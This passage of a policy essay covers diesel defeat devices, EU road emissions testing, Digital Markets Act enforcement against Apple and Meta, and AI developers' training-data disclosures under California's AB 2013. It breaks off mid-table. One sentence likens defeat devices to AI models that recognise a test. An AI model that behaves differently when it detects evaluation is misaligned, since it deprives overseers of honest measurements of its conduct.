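The discovery began when the International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), a non-profit research group, hired engineers at West Virginia University to measure diesel cars in the United States. The ICCT had seen reports that European diesel cars passed their tests but polluted heavily on the road. For *In-Use Emissions Testing of Light-Duty Diesel Vehicles in the United States*, Thompson, Carder and colleagues (2014) attached portable instruments to three cars and drove them on five routes in California, through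 city traffic, on highways and up and down hills. They also drove one car nearly 4,000 kilometres between California and Washington State.

The first car, which had a NOx trap, emitted 15 to 35 times the American limit. The second used AdBlue and emitted 5 to 20 times the limit. The third also used AdBlue but stayed at or below the limit except on the hilly route, where it emitted about ten times the limit. WVU Today's *WVU study found elevated levels of emissions from Volkswagen vehicles* (2015) confirms that the first two cars were Volkswagens. The third was a BMW, and its results suggested that a diesel car could meet the limit in most ordinary driving.

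California's regulator also tested the two Volkswagens in its laboratory, where both passed easily. The first car emitted 22 milligrams of NOx per kilometre, against an American limit of about 43.5. On the road, it emitted roughly 30 to 70 times as much. The researchers measured road emissions with the engine already warm, when NOx should be lower, so a cold engine could not explain the difference.

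Thompson and colleagues warned against generalising from three cars, and their measurements could not show why the emissions were high. Volkswagen at first blamed a software problem that it said a voluntary recall could fix, but the EPA later found that the software detected when a car was being tested. The road test gave regulators a reason to examine the software, but they needed evidence of what it did to prove that it was a defeat device.

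European cars had similar gaps between laboratory and road emissions. The ICCT (2014) later combined measurements from 97 trips by 15 recent diesel cars, including the three American ones. On average, the cars emitted about seven times the Euro 6 limit for NOx on the road.

### A warning about outcome rules, or an argument for them?

Coglianese treats the Volkswagen scandal as a warning about outcome rules. In The Regulatory Review, he calls it shocking that regulators took so many years to discover the problem, and notes that they found it only because a small non-profit group paid for road tests. The delay looks worse because the EPA had already caught manufacturers using the same method in the 1998 case.

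The opposite reading is that an outcome measurement exposed the fraud as soon as someone independent made one. The project received only about $69,000, according to a conference presentation by Carder, Besch and colleagues (2016), and the engineers did not need Volkswagen's source code or cooperation.

A design rule would probably have done worse. The Volkswagens had NOx traps or AdBlue systems, so an inspector checking for this equipment would have passed them. The software turned the equipment down, which an inspector could discover only by measuring the exhaust or studying the code.

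The optimistic reading depends on luck, because nobody had a duty to run the California study. But regulators could have made detection much more likely at little expense. After accusing Volkswagen in September 2015, the EPA tested all 2015 and 2016 diesel car models for defeat devices, and within about six weeks it accused the company again, this time over its three-litre engines. The two American cases are therefore stronger evidence against predictable tests than against outcome rules. This distinction also matters for AI models that can recognise a test.

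### Defeat devices, cold weather and tuning to the test

Most of the cars that polluted heavily on European roads did not have software like Volkswagen's. The Regulatory Review's *On the Pitfalls of Performance Standards*, another essay by Coglianese, distinguishes fraud from "teaching to the test", which is letter-only compliance with an outcome rule. With diesel cars, there is also a large disputed area between the two.

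Volkswagen's software was the clearest kind of defeat device. The company broke the rules and hid the software from regulators, rather than complying only with the letter of the law, although it later tried to defend the software in Europe on the law's wording.

Cold-weather controls are harder to classify. EU law bans any part or program that senses temperature, speed or another parameter and in response makes the emission controls less effective in conditions drivers can reasonably expect. It makes an exception for devices needed to protect the engine from damage or accident and to operate the vehicle safely. *Defeat devices under the U.S. and EU passenger vehicle emissions testing regulations* (Muncrief, German and Schultz, 2016) reports that some Renault cars reduced exhaust recirculation below 17°C and above 35°C, and that Renault relied on this exception. The average temperature in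 Paris is below 17°C 83% of the time, so on these figures the exception covered most driving there.

Renault's lower threshold also matches the lowest temperature that air entering the engine could have during the test. Cockerill notes that this air could never be colder than 17°C because the car had to stand in a warm room beforehand. The match looks suspicious, but it does not show why Renault chose the number.

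Manufacturers had real engineering problems with exhaust recirculation. Recirculated exhaust leaves soot and sticky deposits, which can jam a valve or block a filter. Between August 2003 and August 2007, Renault recorded about 6,000 incidents a month involving the recirculation system. In 2007, one of its diesel cars lost power and caught fire while a journalist was following the Tour de France in it. Cockerill accepts that such problems shaped Renault's plans for later engines.

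Muncrief and colleagues doubt that the risk justifies such wide temperature ranges. A thermostat keeps a running engine at around 90°C whatever the weather, so the coolant temperature would be a better guide to the risk than the outside temperature. They apply a similar argument to BMW. Swiss engineers measured 154 milligrams of NOx per kilometre from a BMW in the official test, but 428 when they repeated the cycle on a road after restarting a warm engine. BMW said that it had to protect the soot filter and other parts. But the American test procedure includes a restart after a ten-minute break, so diesel cars sold there evidently restarted warm without a large increase in NOx.

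Engineers can lawfully tune a car for the official test without giving it a special test mode. They can concentrate on limiting emissions at the test cycle's low speeds and gentle acceleration, and accept higher emissions when a driver accelerates hard. At the cycle's highest rate of acceleration, a car takes about 17 seconds to reach 50 km/h from a standstill, and many drivers accelerate faster. Both sides in the English case agreed that the Euro 5 and Euro 6 limits for these cars applied only in the laboratory test. A manufacturer could therefore obey the limit without serving its purpose, and even a thorough search of the software would find no offence.

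### Nearly the same words in America and Europe

The European definition of a defeat device closely follows the American one. Cockerill traces it to 1997, when Bernd Lange, a member of the European Parliament, proposed a ban because he knew that truck engine makers in the United States had programmed their engines to recognise tests. But the EU adopted the definition without the American procedure for enforcing it.

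A carmaker seeking US approval for a car had to list every device that altered the emission controls, state what it sensed, and justify any loss of effectiveness. The EPA could reject the justification and refuse to approve the car, and it could seek penalties of up to $37,500 per vehicle. The EU rules set no comparable procedure for disclosing a device, claiming an exception or judging the claim. They left penalties to the member states, and by January 2016 only 18 of the 28 had given the European Commission even cursory information about their penalties, according to Muncrief and colleagues.

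This let manufacturers dispute what the rules covered. Volkswagen's representatives told a British parliamentary committee that the EU did not require companies to declare software or forbid a car to recognise a test. They also suggested that exhaust recirculation was not part of the "emission control system" in Euro 5 cars, although it was the main way those cars controlled NOx. If that were right, the ban would not have applied to it.

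The EU Court of Justice rejected this argument in December 2020. It ruled that exhaust recirculation is part of the emission control system, and that preventing wear or deposits cannot justify a defeat device. The exception covers only an immediate risk of damage that would create a specific danger while somebody is driving. In July 2022 the Court considered Volkswagen software that kept recirculation fully active only between 15 and 33°C. It held that temperatures outside this range are normal in the EU, and that a manufacturer cannot rely on the exception if the device would operate for most of the year. In March 2023 it added that buyers may be entitled to compensation from the manufacturer.

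These rulings removed most of the literal arguments for cold-weather controls, but they came years after many of the cars were sold. An American manufacturer would have had to defend the same device before selling any cars.

### The English judgment of 2026

The English High Court has since defined defeat devices more narrowly. On 10 July 2026 Cockerill ruled on legal issues in claims by around 1.6 million owners of diesel cars, using 20 sample vehicles from five manufacturers. The owners alleged roughly 40 kinds of defeat device, only about seven of which were said to recognise the test. Under *Pan-NOx Diesel Emissions Group Litigation* (2026), a defeat device must sense some feature of the test and have the purpose of making the emission controls work better during it. Proof that the controls worked less well outside the test was not enough.

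The court rejected most of the allegations. It found against the manufacturers on a coolant temperature device in some Mercedes cars, which an update had removed in December 2015, and a fuel-injection strategy in some Peugeot and Citroën cars. It added that if its definition of a defeat device was wrong, most allegations would still fail, but the owners would have proved more defeat devices, including at least one for each lead manufacturer.

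The owners read the definition so broadly that a device that slightly reduced recirculation for a moment or two at −10°C would be unlawful, and practically every Euro 5 and Euro 6 diesel car might contain one. Some of the manufacturers' arguments would have come close to letting them do anything as long as the car passed the test. The purpose requirement avoids the first result but makes the law harder to enforce, because outsiders can measure a car's exhaust but not the intention behind a device.

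Deciding what each device did was also very expensive, and the case shows how much argument a ban on certain designs can cause. The parties had to restore old software to the sample cars and test them again, and the experts' reports ran to more than 10,000 pages. The manufacturers later asked for more than £120 million in interim legal costs, according to Law360's *Carmakers Seek £120M In Interim Costs After Dieselgate Win*. West Virginia University had measured the emissions of three cars for less than a thousandth of that sum.

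Claims Journal's *Carmakers Broadly Win Round One in Massive UK Suits Over Diesel Emissions* (2026) reports that the ruling will also apply to about 800,000 similar claims against other carmakers, and that the owners' lawyers say it interprets the law much more narrowly than courts elsewhere in Europe do. The lawyers intend to ask the Court of Appeal directly for permission to appeal, according to Leigh Day's *Lawyers to appeal Dieselgate trial judgment* (2026). The High Court scheduled a further trial for October 2026 on the consequences of any breaches, including damages.

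### Testing on the road

The EU began to fix its test long before these disputes ended. Since September 2017, new car models have had to pass a Real Driving Emissions test, in which portable equipment measures the exhaust in traffic. The trip lasts 90 to 120 minutes and covers roughly equal distances of urban, rural and motorway driving. The test does not set a speed for each second, so software cannot recognise it by matching the drive to a known pattern.

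Portable instruments are less precise than laboratory ones, and manufacturers wanted time to adapt, so the EU allowed a tolerance. It first set the road limit at 2.1 times the laboratory limit, which let a Euro 6 diesel car emit 168 milligrams per kilometre on the road instead of 80. This was almost as much as the Euro 5 laboratory limit. The EU later reduced the multiplier twice.

| New models from | Multiplier | Diesel NOx limit on the road |
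|---|---|---|
| September 2017 | 2.1 | 168 mg/km |
| January 2020 | 1.43 | 114 mg/km |
| September 2023 | 1.1 | 88 mg/km |

Paris, Brussels and Madrid challenged the original tolerance, arguing that the Commission had weakened a limit set by the legislature. The EU's General Court agreed in 2018. The Court of Justice overturned that judgment in 2022 because the cities had no right to bring the case, so it did not rule on whether the tolerance was lawful.

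Even the generous first version of the road test made a large difference. Independent road tests of diesel cars approved since then have generally found NOx close to or below the 80-milligram limit, compared with an average of about seven times the limit in 2014. Some of the improvement may have come from AdBlue systems, which manufacturers were already adopting in place of NOx traps and which can convert more than 90% of the NOx in good conditions. But earlier cars often had suitable equipment too, and the road test gave manufacturers a reason to keep it working.

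Engineers can still learn the limits of the on-road test. It restricts speed, temperature and changes in altitude, and each of its three parts must cover at least 16 kilometres, so regulators learn little from it about a cold car on a two-kilometre trip to the shops. Manufacturers can also choose which car to present for approval.

Checks on cars already in use can help with that last problem, provided they do not just repeat the approval test. Under the older rules, a car in service had to pass the same laboratory cycle, and Volkswagen's software would have recognised it again. Since September 2020, the European Commission has been able to run its own tests on cars on the market and fine manufacturers up to €30,000 per vehicle.

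In remote sensing, an instrument beside the road shines a beam through the exhaust of each passing car to measure the ratio of NOx to carbon dioxide, while a camera reads the number plate to identify the model. A single reading takes less than a second and is weak evidence about the model, because the driver may have just accelerated. But thousands of readings can show that a model has unusually high NOx emissions, and an inspector can then test examples of it properly. The roadside readings can be taken without the manufacturer or the driver knowing.

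The EU has also adopted a disclosure procedure close to the American one. Since May 2016, manufacturers have had to describe their normal emission strategy and every exception to it. Under Commission guidance from 2017, they should prove that a claimed exception prevents sudden and irreparable damage, and the long-term durability of the engine does not count as a reason.

The next standard, Euro 7, ties this paperwork to measured results. Cockerill reports that its implementing rules let a manufacturer leave an exception out of the detailed documents if, for example, emissions stay within the legal limits while the exception is active. Inspectors can then spend their time on software that might cause excess pollution. A firm could exploit this exemption if nobody checked its measurements, so the rule depends on sound road tests.

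As adopted in 2024, the Euro 7 regulation applies to new types of car from 29 November 2026 and to all new cars a year later. It keeps the 80-milligram limit for diesel cars but also requires cars to monitor their own emissions in use. This could replace occasional tests with a nearly continuous record. But the manufacturer designs the monitoring system, so regulators will still need some measurements that don't pass through the manufacturer's software.

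### Official and real fuel consumption

Fuel consumption has no equivalent on-road limit. The official figures come from a newer laboratory cycle that is faster and less gentle than the old one, and the EU uses the resulting carbon dioxide figures to set targets for each manufacturer's average new car. New cars record how much fuel they use, and the Commission collects the data. In March 2024 the Commission reported that petrol and diesel cars registered in 2021 used about a fifth more fuel on the road than in the official test.

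Most of this gap could exist without gaming. Drivers carry luggage, use air conditioning and drive fast in cold weather, and a single test cannot represent all these conditions. The gap mainly becomes a problem when it is much larger for some cars than for others. If it were the same for every manufacturer, buyers could still compare models and regulators could set a stricter target to allow for it.

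The Commission found that plug-in hybrids, which have a combustion engine and a battery that drivers can charge from the mains, emitted on average about 3.5 times as much carbon dioxide on the road as their official figures indicated. The main reason was an assumption about how much of their driving owners would do on electricity. The official calculation combines a measurement taken with the battery charged and another taken with it empty, and uses that assumed share to weight them.

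Suppose a hybrid uses 7 litres of petrol per 100 kilometres with the engine running and none on electricity. If the rules assume that owners drive 80% of the distance on electricity, the official figure is 20% of 7, or 1.4 litres. If owners drive only 30% of the distance on electricity, the car uses 4.9 litres, which is 3.5 times as much. This gap can arise even if the laboratory measures both modes perfectly and the manufacturer uses no defeat device.

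The error still rewarded manufacturers for selling plug-in hybrids to people who seldom charged them, such as employees whose companies paid for petrol. Each sale lowered the manufacturer's official average. A rule based on real consumption would remove that reward, but it would also hold the manufacturer responsible for something that drivers partly control. The EU has so far chosen to correct the assumption by lowering the electric share used in the calculation for new models from 2025. If the assumed share in the example fell to 50%, the official figure would rise to 3.5 litres and most of the gap would disappear, although the car would burn as much petrol as before.

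## The enforcement record of the Digital Markets Act

An emissions regulator can check a car's exhaust against a limit in milligrams, but no comparable number exists for how freely an app developer can do business on an iPhone. The Digital Markets Act therefore backs its list of specific duties with a duty to make compliance effective.

### The text of the Act

The specific duties are in Articles 5 to 7. The duties in Article 5 apply as written. For example, Article 5(4) requires a gatekeeper to let businesses promote offers to their customers and conclude contracts with them, "free of charge", whether or not they use the gatekeeper's platform. Directing customers to such offers is called *steering*. The duties in Article 6 may need more detail, such as giving rival device makers access to the phone features that the gatekeeper's own devices use. Article 7 requires messaging services to exchange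 messages with rivals on request.

Under the effectiveness duty in Article 8(1), a gatekeeper must "ensure and demonstrate" that it complies, and its measures must be effective in achieving the aims of the Act and of the particular obligation. Under Article 11, the gatekeeper must describe its measures in a detailed report within six months of designation, publish a summary, and update both at least once a year.

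Article 13, the Act's anti-avoidance clause, forbids any behaviour that undermines effective compliance, whether contractual, commercial or technical, and expressly covers interface design. A gatekeeper also may not make it "unduly difficult" for people to use their rights under the Act, for example by presenting a choice in a non-neutral way.

If the Commission suspects a breach, it can adopt a non-compliance decision and fine the company up to 10% of its worldwide turnover. Three such decisions within eight years count as systematic non-compliance, which can lead to stronger remedies, including structural ones. The Commission can instead open proceedings under Article 8(2) and, within six months, adopt a *specification decision* setting out the measures the gatekeeper must take. It can do this for the duties in Articles 6 and 7, but for those in Article 5 only when it is pursuing circumvention.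 The steering duty is in Article 5, so the Commission could not have just specified Apple's steering terms at the start.

The effectiveness duty resembles an outcome rule, but the Act includes no test for it and sets no minimum number of developers who steer customers to outside offers or of customers who follow them. The Commission doesn't have to measure the effects of a breach either. In its decision on Apple's steering rules, it relied on a passage in the Act's preamble under which its assessment does not depend on how a gatekeeper's conduct actually affects competition. Officials have judged effectiveness mostly by reading contracts, looking at screens and asking whether somebody could realistically use the right.

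### Apple's terms of March 2024

The European Commission's steering decision, *Case DMA.100109* (2025), describes Apple's conduct before and after the deadline. Under its original terms, Apple took 30% of in-app purchases of digital goods, or 15% from some developers. A music app could not show its users a message that the same subscription cost less on the developer's website.

When the duties took effect on 7 March 2024, Apple kept these terms and offered new ones alongside them. Developers who accepted the new terms could link from their apps to their own websites, but Apple allowed only one link per app in each national store. The link had to open in the phone's browser and could not pass on any data, so customers had to type in their names and email addresses again. Each time customers followed the link, they saw a warning in large bold type that Apple was not responsible for the privacy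 or security of purchases on the web.

Apple charged 17% on anything the customer bought on the website within seven days of following the link. The rate was 10% for small developers and for subscriptions after their first year. Music streaming services could choose separate terms, under which Apple charged 27%, including on each automatic subscription renewal.

The new terms also included the Core Technology Fee, under which Apple charged €0.50 for each user's first installation or update in a 12-month period, above a threshold of one million. A hypothetical free game might have three million such installs a year and €600,000 in sales of digital extras. Under the old terms, Apple would take 30%, or €180,000. If the developer switched to the new terms and sold everything through a link, it would owe 17%, or €102,000, plus €1 million for the two million installs above the threshold. The total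 would be almost twice its sales, so the developer could not afford to use its permission to steer customers.

Even developers below the threshold gained little from steering. Under the new terms, a purchase through Apple's own payment system cost the developer 20%, while a purchase through a link cost 17% plus card processing fees. If those fees were 3%, the developer would have no savings to advertise as a discount.

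### Why permission was not enough

The Commission opened its investigation 18 days after the deadline. Apple's main defence was that to "allow" something is to "give permission for someone to do something", and that it had given permission. It also had a reasonable textual argument, because Articles 6(3) and 6(4) require gatekeepers to "allow and technically enable" certain things, whereas Article 5(4) requires them only to "allow". Lawyers often infer from such a difference that the legislator meant to require less.

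The Commission answered with the effectiveness duty in Article 8(1). It said the test was whether developers could steer users in practice, not whether Apple's terms "theoretically permitted" it. It said Article 6 contains extra words because opening up an operating system takes more technical work. Perkins Coie's *European Commission Finds Apple’s Steering Practices Breach the DMA*, a law firm's summary, concludes that a gatekeeper must actively enable steering, not merely refrain from obstructing it. Without Article 8(1), Apple's reading of "allow" would have been much harder to reject.

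Apple and the Commission had both measured little when they disputed the warning screen. Apple said customers were not used to buying digital goods from anyone else and might forget a warning they had seen only once. The Commission thought one warning was enough and that the wording suggested a danger for which Apple had given no evidence. It ordered Apple to make any future warning neutral and base it on "tangible, verifiable data".

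This part of the order comes close to an outcome test. Apple could run a randomised comparison of warnings, like the one for consent banners, and measure how many customers abandoned the purchase and how many understood who was selling to them. If a frightening warning made many more customers leave than a plain one did, but informed them no better, Apple could hardly call it neutral.

Apple's fees were harder to assess because the Act's preamble allows a gatekeeper to be paid for the "initial acquisition" of a customer, that is, for bringing the customer and the developer together. The Commission said that such a fee must relate to that first contact, reflect its value and not last indefinitely. It also said Apple could not charge for "gatekeeper value", the extra amount a platform can demand because businesses have no other way to reach its users.

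Apple complained that the Commission had never told it what fee would be acceptable. The Commission replied that Apple had to set the fee and justify it. An effectiveness duty shifts the burden of proof to the company in this way. Apple's complaint has some merit, because a company cannot easily calculate how much of its price comes from market power. Apple had less excuse for its original terms. It did not dispute that they banned steering inside apps, and argued only that developers could choose the other terms. The Commission held that each set of terms had to comply separately.

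Apple also objected that nobody had proved its charge discouraged developers from steering. The Commission answered that the charge must reduce the incentive to steer because it reduces what a developer earns. That reasoning is sound, but it doesn't establish how many developers would have steered if links had been free.

On 23 April 2025, the Commission fined Apple €500 million, about 0.14% of its annual turnover of roughly €361 billion. The Commission called the amount proportionate and treated the newness of the law as a mitigating factor.

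By a rough calculation, Apple could easily have recovered its €500 million fine by delaying compliance. At a 30% charge, it earns that amount from about €1.7 billion of purchases. Perkins Coie puts the average number of App Store users in the EU at about 130 million, which makes this roughly €13 per user, or about €1 a month over the 13 months of the breach. If the restrictions kept that much spending away from free links, the extra revenue would have covered the fine. The actual amount is unknown and may have been smaller, because many customers would have stayed with Apple's payment system anyway.

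### From the fine to the settlement

Apple showed in August 2024 that it could loosen its rules on links when it published draft terms that allowed any number of links and added two new fees. It asked developers for comments but had not put the terms into effect when the Commission issued its decision eight months later. The decision gave Apple 60 days to comply.

In June 2025 Apple relaxed the restrictions on links but introduced a more complicated set of charges. These included an initial acquisition fee and a store services fee, according to *Apple makes further concessions as EU's Digital Markets Act gains traction* (2026), an analysis by Xinhua, China's state news agency. *DMA Health Check*, a briefing by the Coalition for App Fairness, a campaign group for app developers, says the combined charges came to as much as 20% and that a warning screen still discouraged customers.

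On 18 August 2026, Apple (2026) announced terms that it said resolved its disagreements with the Commission. The new terms replaced all earlier sets from 1 October and abolished the per-install, acquisition and store services fees.

| Date | Full months after the deadline | Apple's charge on a purchase through a link | Other terms or events |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before 7 March 2024 | – | Links banned | 30% on purchases inside the app (reduced rate 15%) |
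| 7 March 2024 | 0 | 17% (reduced rate 10%); 27% under the music terms | One link per store; warning every time; €0.50 per install above one million |
| 23 April 2025 | 13 | Unchanged | €500 million fine |
| June 2025 | 15 | Up to 20% in combined fees | Fewer restrictions on links |
| 18 August 2026 | 29 | Unchanged until October | Apple announces settlement |
| 1 October 2026 | 30 | 15% (reduced rate 10%) | Per-install fee abolished; 26% on purchases through Apple's payment system (reduced rate 15%) |

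Over almost 31 months, Apple's standard charge on purchases through links fell only two percentage points from its March 2024 level, and the reduced rate did not fall. These figures understate the change, because the hypothetical game with €600,000 in sales would now owe Apple €90,000 if it sold everything through links, instead of €1.1 million.

Steering also saves developers more than before. On a €10 purchase, a developer at the standard rate pays Apple €2.60 through Apple's payment system and €1.50 through a link. After 30 cents for card processing, the link saves 80 cents, which the developer can share with the customer. A small developer pays €1.50 through Apple's system and €1.00 through a link, so the link saves only 20 cents after card processing. For the first time in the EU, developers can offer Apple's payment system and an alternative side by side, so customers can compare prices.

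A 15% charge is still hard to reconcile with "free of charge". In its announcement, Apple justifies its charges by citing the many ways it creates value for developers' apps. It made much the same case during the investigation, saying it charged for the "significant value and services" it provided, and the Commission rejected that argument. The Commission may have concluded that a workable compromise was better than years of litigation. But someone who had read only the April 2025 decision would not have expected the Commission to accept a permanent percentage charge on purchases outside the app.

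The new terms also restrict links on grounds that Apple describes as child safety. Apps in the Kids category cannot link to websites for purchases, and neither can any App Store app when the user is under 13. Users under 18 must involve a parent. Apple says it worked with the Commission on these measures. They serve a real purpose, although it is not the purpose of Article 5(4). The April 2025 decision suggests that Apple should be able to show that they are necessary and proportionate.

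### Whether the settlement serves the purpose

Xinhua reports that a Commission spokesperson welcomed the August terms and promised to monitor how Apple implemented them. Most of the companies and groups that reacted have a stake in the outcome. Paulo Trezentos, who runs the rival app store Aptoide, called the announcement one of the most significant changes since the Act took effect and said that removing the per-install fee could make competition fairer. Alex Moore of the campaign group Open Web Advocacy was more sceptical. Apple will charge 5% on digital sales in apps installed from other stores or the web, and a rival store has to earn its own income on top of that. Moore argued that the charge still gives Apple a major advantage.

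*New EU App Store Terms to Comply With DMA* (Tsai, 2026) collects reactions from developers and commentators. Epic Games, a longstanding opponent of Apple's fees, called the new charges "junk fees" and pointed to the words "free of charge". The technology writer John Gruber, who is not a party to the dispute, called the outcome a "near-total victory for Apple". *Apple caves on EU App Store fees to end the DMA fight* (Stanciuc, 2026) instead presents the same terms as a concession by Apple.

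Some of the criticism is overstated. The Coalition for App Fairness said that combined charges of up to 20% were more than Apple had charged before the Act. Apple's standard rate on in-app purchases was then 30%, so the comparison works only for purchases customers made after finding a developer's website on their own. The Coalition also contrasted the EU with the United States, where a federal judge had ordered Apple to permit steering without charge. Apple has since sought a 15% charge there too. The commentator M.G. Siegler, whom Tsai quotes, thinks the EU deal could help Apple persuade the American court that such a charge is fair. If he is right, the EU compromise would weaken enforcement in the United States.

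The critics have the better argument on the text. Article 5(4) requires steering to be free of charge, and a permanent percentage charge goes beyond the preamble's exception, which covers payment for introducing a customer. The terms have applied for only two months, so there is not yet evidence on whether the Act has made steering useful. Relevant figures would include the share of developers who add links, the share of their sales made through those links, and how much less customers pay. If hardly any developers had added links after a year, Apple would find it difficult to argue that its measures were effective.

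### Meta's pay-or-consent model

Meta's case concerned personal data. Article 5(2) forbids a gatekeeper to combine a person's data from different services unless it has offered the person a "specific choice" and the person has given consent that meets the GDPR standard. If the person refuses, the gatekeeper may ask again for the same purpose only once a year. This limit is stricter than the four-month wait the Council wants for cookie banners.

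In October 2023, Meta announced a pay-or-consent model for Facebook and Instagram in the EU. People could refuse personalised advertising by paying a monthly subscription, so Meta could argue that anyone who stayed on the free service had chosen to share their data.

The European Commission's *Annual report on the implementation of Regulation (EU) 2022/1925* (2026) explains why the Commission rejected Meta's paid service without ads as the alternative for users who refuse consent. Those users must have access to a service that uses less of their data but is otherwise equivalent, and the paid service did not meet that requirement. The Commission also found that Meta's users could not consent freely. It fined Meta €200 million on the same day that it fined Apple. Meta has appealed.

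The fine covered only March to November 2024. That November, Meta introduced another free version, which it said used less personal data. According to the European Audiovisual Observatory (2025), the Commission asked Meta for evidence of that version's impact in practice. In December 2025, 21 months after the deadline, Meta announced another choice for 2026, between sharing all data for fully personalised ads and sharing less for more limited personalisation. The Commission said it would seek evidence on its impact and uptake.

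Both companies first offered an option that few people would want to use, then replaced it in stages under pressure from the Commission. The word "equivalent" gave the Commission a more definite standard than it had for Apple's fees, but the Commission still needs a way to test equivalence. A free version that uses less data could interrupt people with long advertisements, and many would find it much worse. An inspector could compare the features, number of ads and length of interruptions, or ask a random sample of users to try both versions.

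Uptake is harder to interpret. If only 5% of users chose less personalisation, they might be the only ones who cared, or Meta might have designed the screen badly. Two other gatekeepers, Microsoft and Google's parent company Alphabet, introduced consent screens for combining data across their services, and the Commission reports that a significant percentage of users refused. If a far smaller percentage refused at Meta, that would be a good reason to investigate its screen. But people may feel differently about a search engine and a social network, so the comparison could not establish a breach by itself.

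### When the regulator specifies the design

The Commission took a different approach to interoperability, the ability of other companies' products to work with the iPhone. Article 6(7) requires Apple to give those companies free and effective access to the same features that its own products use. A rival smartwatch, for example, may need iPhone functions that Apple has reserved for its own watch.

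In March 2025, about a year after the deadline, the Commission issued two specification decisions to Apple. One set conditions for how watches and other connected devices can access iOS, the iPhone's operating system. The other set a process for developers to request access to features. Neither imposed a fine. The first is largely a design rule for one company, while the second is closer to a process rule and suits features that do not exist yet.

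This approach leaves Apple much less room to argue than it had over steering. Apple knows what it must build, and a rival can check whether the feature is there. The Act also lets other companies comment before the Commission decides, which helps because they know where their products fail. But officials need a lot of technical knowledge to write such a decision, and a detailed list suited to one generation of phones may not suit the next. The effectiveness duty still matters after specification, because the Commission can reopen the decision if the measures turn out to be ineffective.

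The dates alone do not show that specification is faster. The Commission issued the interoperability decisions only a month before the fines, and Apple's engineers then had to build the features. The advantage of specification is that any later argument starts from a detailed text. The Commission used the same procedure for Google in January 2026, opening two cases on interoperability and the sharing of search data.

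In its steering decision, the Commission also specified many design details. It ordered Apple to permit any number of link destinations, let links carry data and allow purchases on web pages shown inside the app. Apple then relaxed its restrictions on links but moved to a new fee structure, for which the Commission had set principles but no number. McBarnet described this pattern in tax law.

### Choice screens and market share

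Under a design rule in Article 6(3), a gatekeeper must show people a list of the main browsers when they first use its own browser and ask them to choose one. The intended outcome is that people can use the browser they want instead of whichever one came with the phone.

The European Commission investigated Apple's choice screen in 2024 and closed the case in April 2025 without finding a breach. By then Apple had made the screen easier to use and other default settings easier to change. The Commission's *Review of Regulation (EU) 2022/1925* (2026), its first formal review of the Act, says that makers of alternative browsers have reported a surge in use thanks to choice screens. These companies want the rule to continue, and a percentage increase can be misleading for a small product. A browser that doubles its use may have grown only from 1% to 2% of the market.

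Market share is a weak measure of the choice screen's effect because it changes slowly and for many reasons. If one in five iPhone users sees the screen in a given year and one in ten of those leaves Safari, Safari's share falls by only two percentage points. An advertising campaign or a popular new feature could have as large an effect. And if most people prefer Safari, even a perfectly fair screen will barely change its share.

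A large shift away from Safari would not prove success either, because users may move to Chrome, which belongs to Google, another gatekeeper. Smaller browser companies would then be no better off.

A better measure would test whether people choose what they prefer. The gatekeeper could show the browsers in random order and record how often people choose each one from each position. If people know what they want, they should choose a browser about as often when it is at the bottom of the list as when it is at the top. If every browser is chosen much more often when listed first, many people are probably pressing the first option, and the screen needs more information or a simpler layout. An independent researcher could also ask a random sample of users, a month later, which browser they had meant to choose and whether they were still using it.

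These tests would measure the quality of the choice without requiring any particular browser to win. They would be hard to game by adjusting a total, because the results have to match for individual users. The gatekeeper would still run the choice screen and hold the data, so the regulator would need the raw records, or outsiders would need permission to repeat the test on new phones.

### Courts and the Commission's review

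So far the courts have settled more about who must comply than about what effective compliance means. On 8 July 2026, the EU's General Court dismissed Apple's challenges to its designation, according to Xinhua's *EU court upholds decision designating Apple as gatekeeper under Digital Markets Act* (2026). Apple had argued that its App Stores on different devices were separate services, which would have let it argue that some were too small for the Act to cover. The court treated them as one service because they all connect app developers with users. The judgment did not concern the steering fine, so it leaves open whether judges will accept the Commission's reading of "allow".

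In its April 2026 review, the Commission concluded that the Act was fit for purpose and needed no revision. It cited as evidence new app stores, new tools for moving personal data, and messaging services that can now exchange messages with WhatsApp. But it acknowledged that some gatekeepers had adopted approaches that may delay or limit effective implementation. The Commission had proposed the Act and now enforces it, so it had an interest in a favourable result.

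In *If the DMA is fit for purpose why are the gatekeepers winning?* (2026), EDRi, a network of digital rights groups, blames weak enforcement and political interference for the gatekeepers' continued dominance. *Two years of DMA* (Heinz and Batista Cabanas, 2026) reports that the European Parliament has also called for faster and stronger enforcement. Both critics fault the Commission for not using the effectiveness duty quickly or firmly enough, rather than the duty itself.

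The record is too small to settle that dispute. By April 2026, the Commission had designated seven gatekeepers with a total of 23 services. It had opened seven non-compliance cases, of which two had ended in fines, one had closed without a finding and four were still open. It had also opened four specification cases and completed two. The Commission chose which cases to open, and it may have chosen the worst conduct, the clearest law or the companies that drew the most complaints. We therefore cannot infer from the two fines how often gatekeepers comply only with the letter of the Act.

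The published cases may also understate what the Act has achieved. The Commission describes regulatory dialogue as its main method of enforcement, and when a gatekeeper drops a bad plan after a meeting, the change does not appear in the list of decisions. Outsiders also cannot tell how much the Commission conceded in those meetings.

Settlements can also leave the meaning of a rule unresolved. Apple's agreement gave developers better terms without a final judgment, which could have taken years. But it produced no ruling on whether a 15% charge is compatible with "free of charge", so the next gatekeeper can argue that the words allow some charge and start negotiating over the percentage.

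## Audits and disputes over what AI developers disclose

So far, AI developers' duties are mostly to publish documents, so an outsider can check a good deal by reading them. California's training-data law, AB 2013, is the easiest to check because it lists what a developer must disclose.

### The twelve items in AB 2013

California's AB 2013, now section 3111 of the state's Civil Code, took effect on 1 January 2026. It requires developers who offer Californians a generative AI system to post documentation about the system's training data on their websites. The documentation must include a "high-level summary" of the datasets that covers twelve listed items, so the law is a design-based rule for what developers disclose.

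OpenAI's *Training Data Summary Pursuant to California Civil Code Section 3111* takes about 300 words and covers all the company's systems together. Anthropic's filing is longer and goes through the items one by one. Two publications make a comparison possible: a law firm's review, Goodwin's *California's AB 2013 Takes Effect* (2026), and a critical essay by Tyler Johnston, *Why is Anthropic's training data disclosure AI-generated?*, which quotes Anthropic's filing at length. (Tokens are the pieces of words and other data that a model processes.)

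| What the law asks for | OpenAI's answer | Anthropic's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Sources or owners of the datasets | Public data, partners, users, human trainers, synthetic data | Much the same categories |
| Number of data points (a range is enough) | "Trillions of tokens" | "Billions of tokens" |
| Types of data | Text, images, audio, audiovisual | Text, images, human preferences, safety and adversarial data |
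| Whether any data is under copyright, trademark or patent | Some "may be" under copyright | May include material that others own |
| Whether the developer bought or licensed datasets | Mentions partners but no terms | Mentions commercial arrangements |
| Whether they include personal information | Some data may | Yes, "incidentally" |
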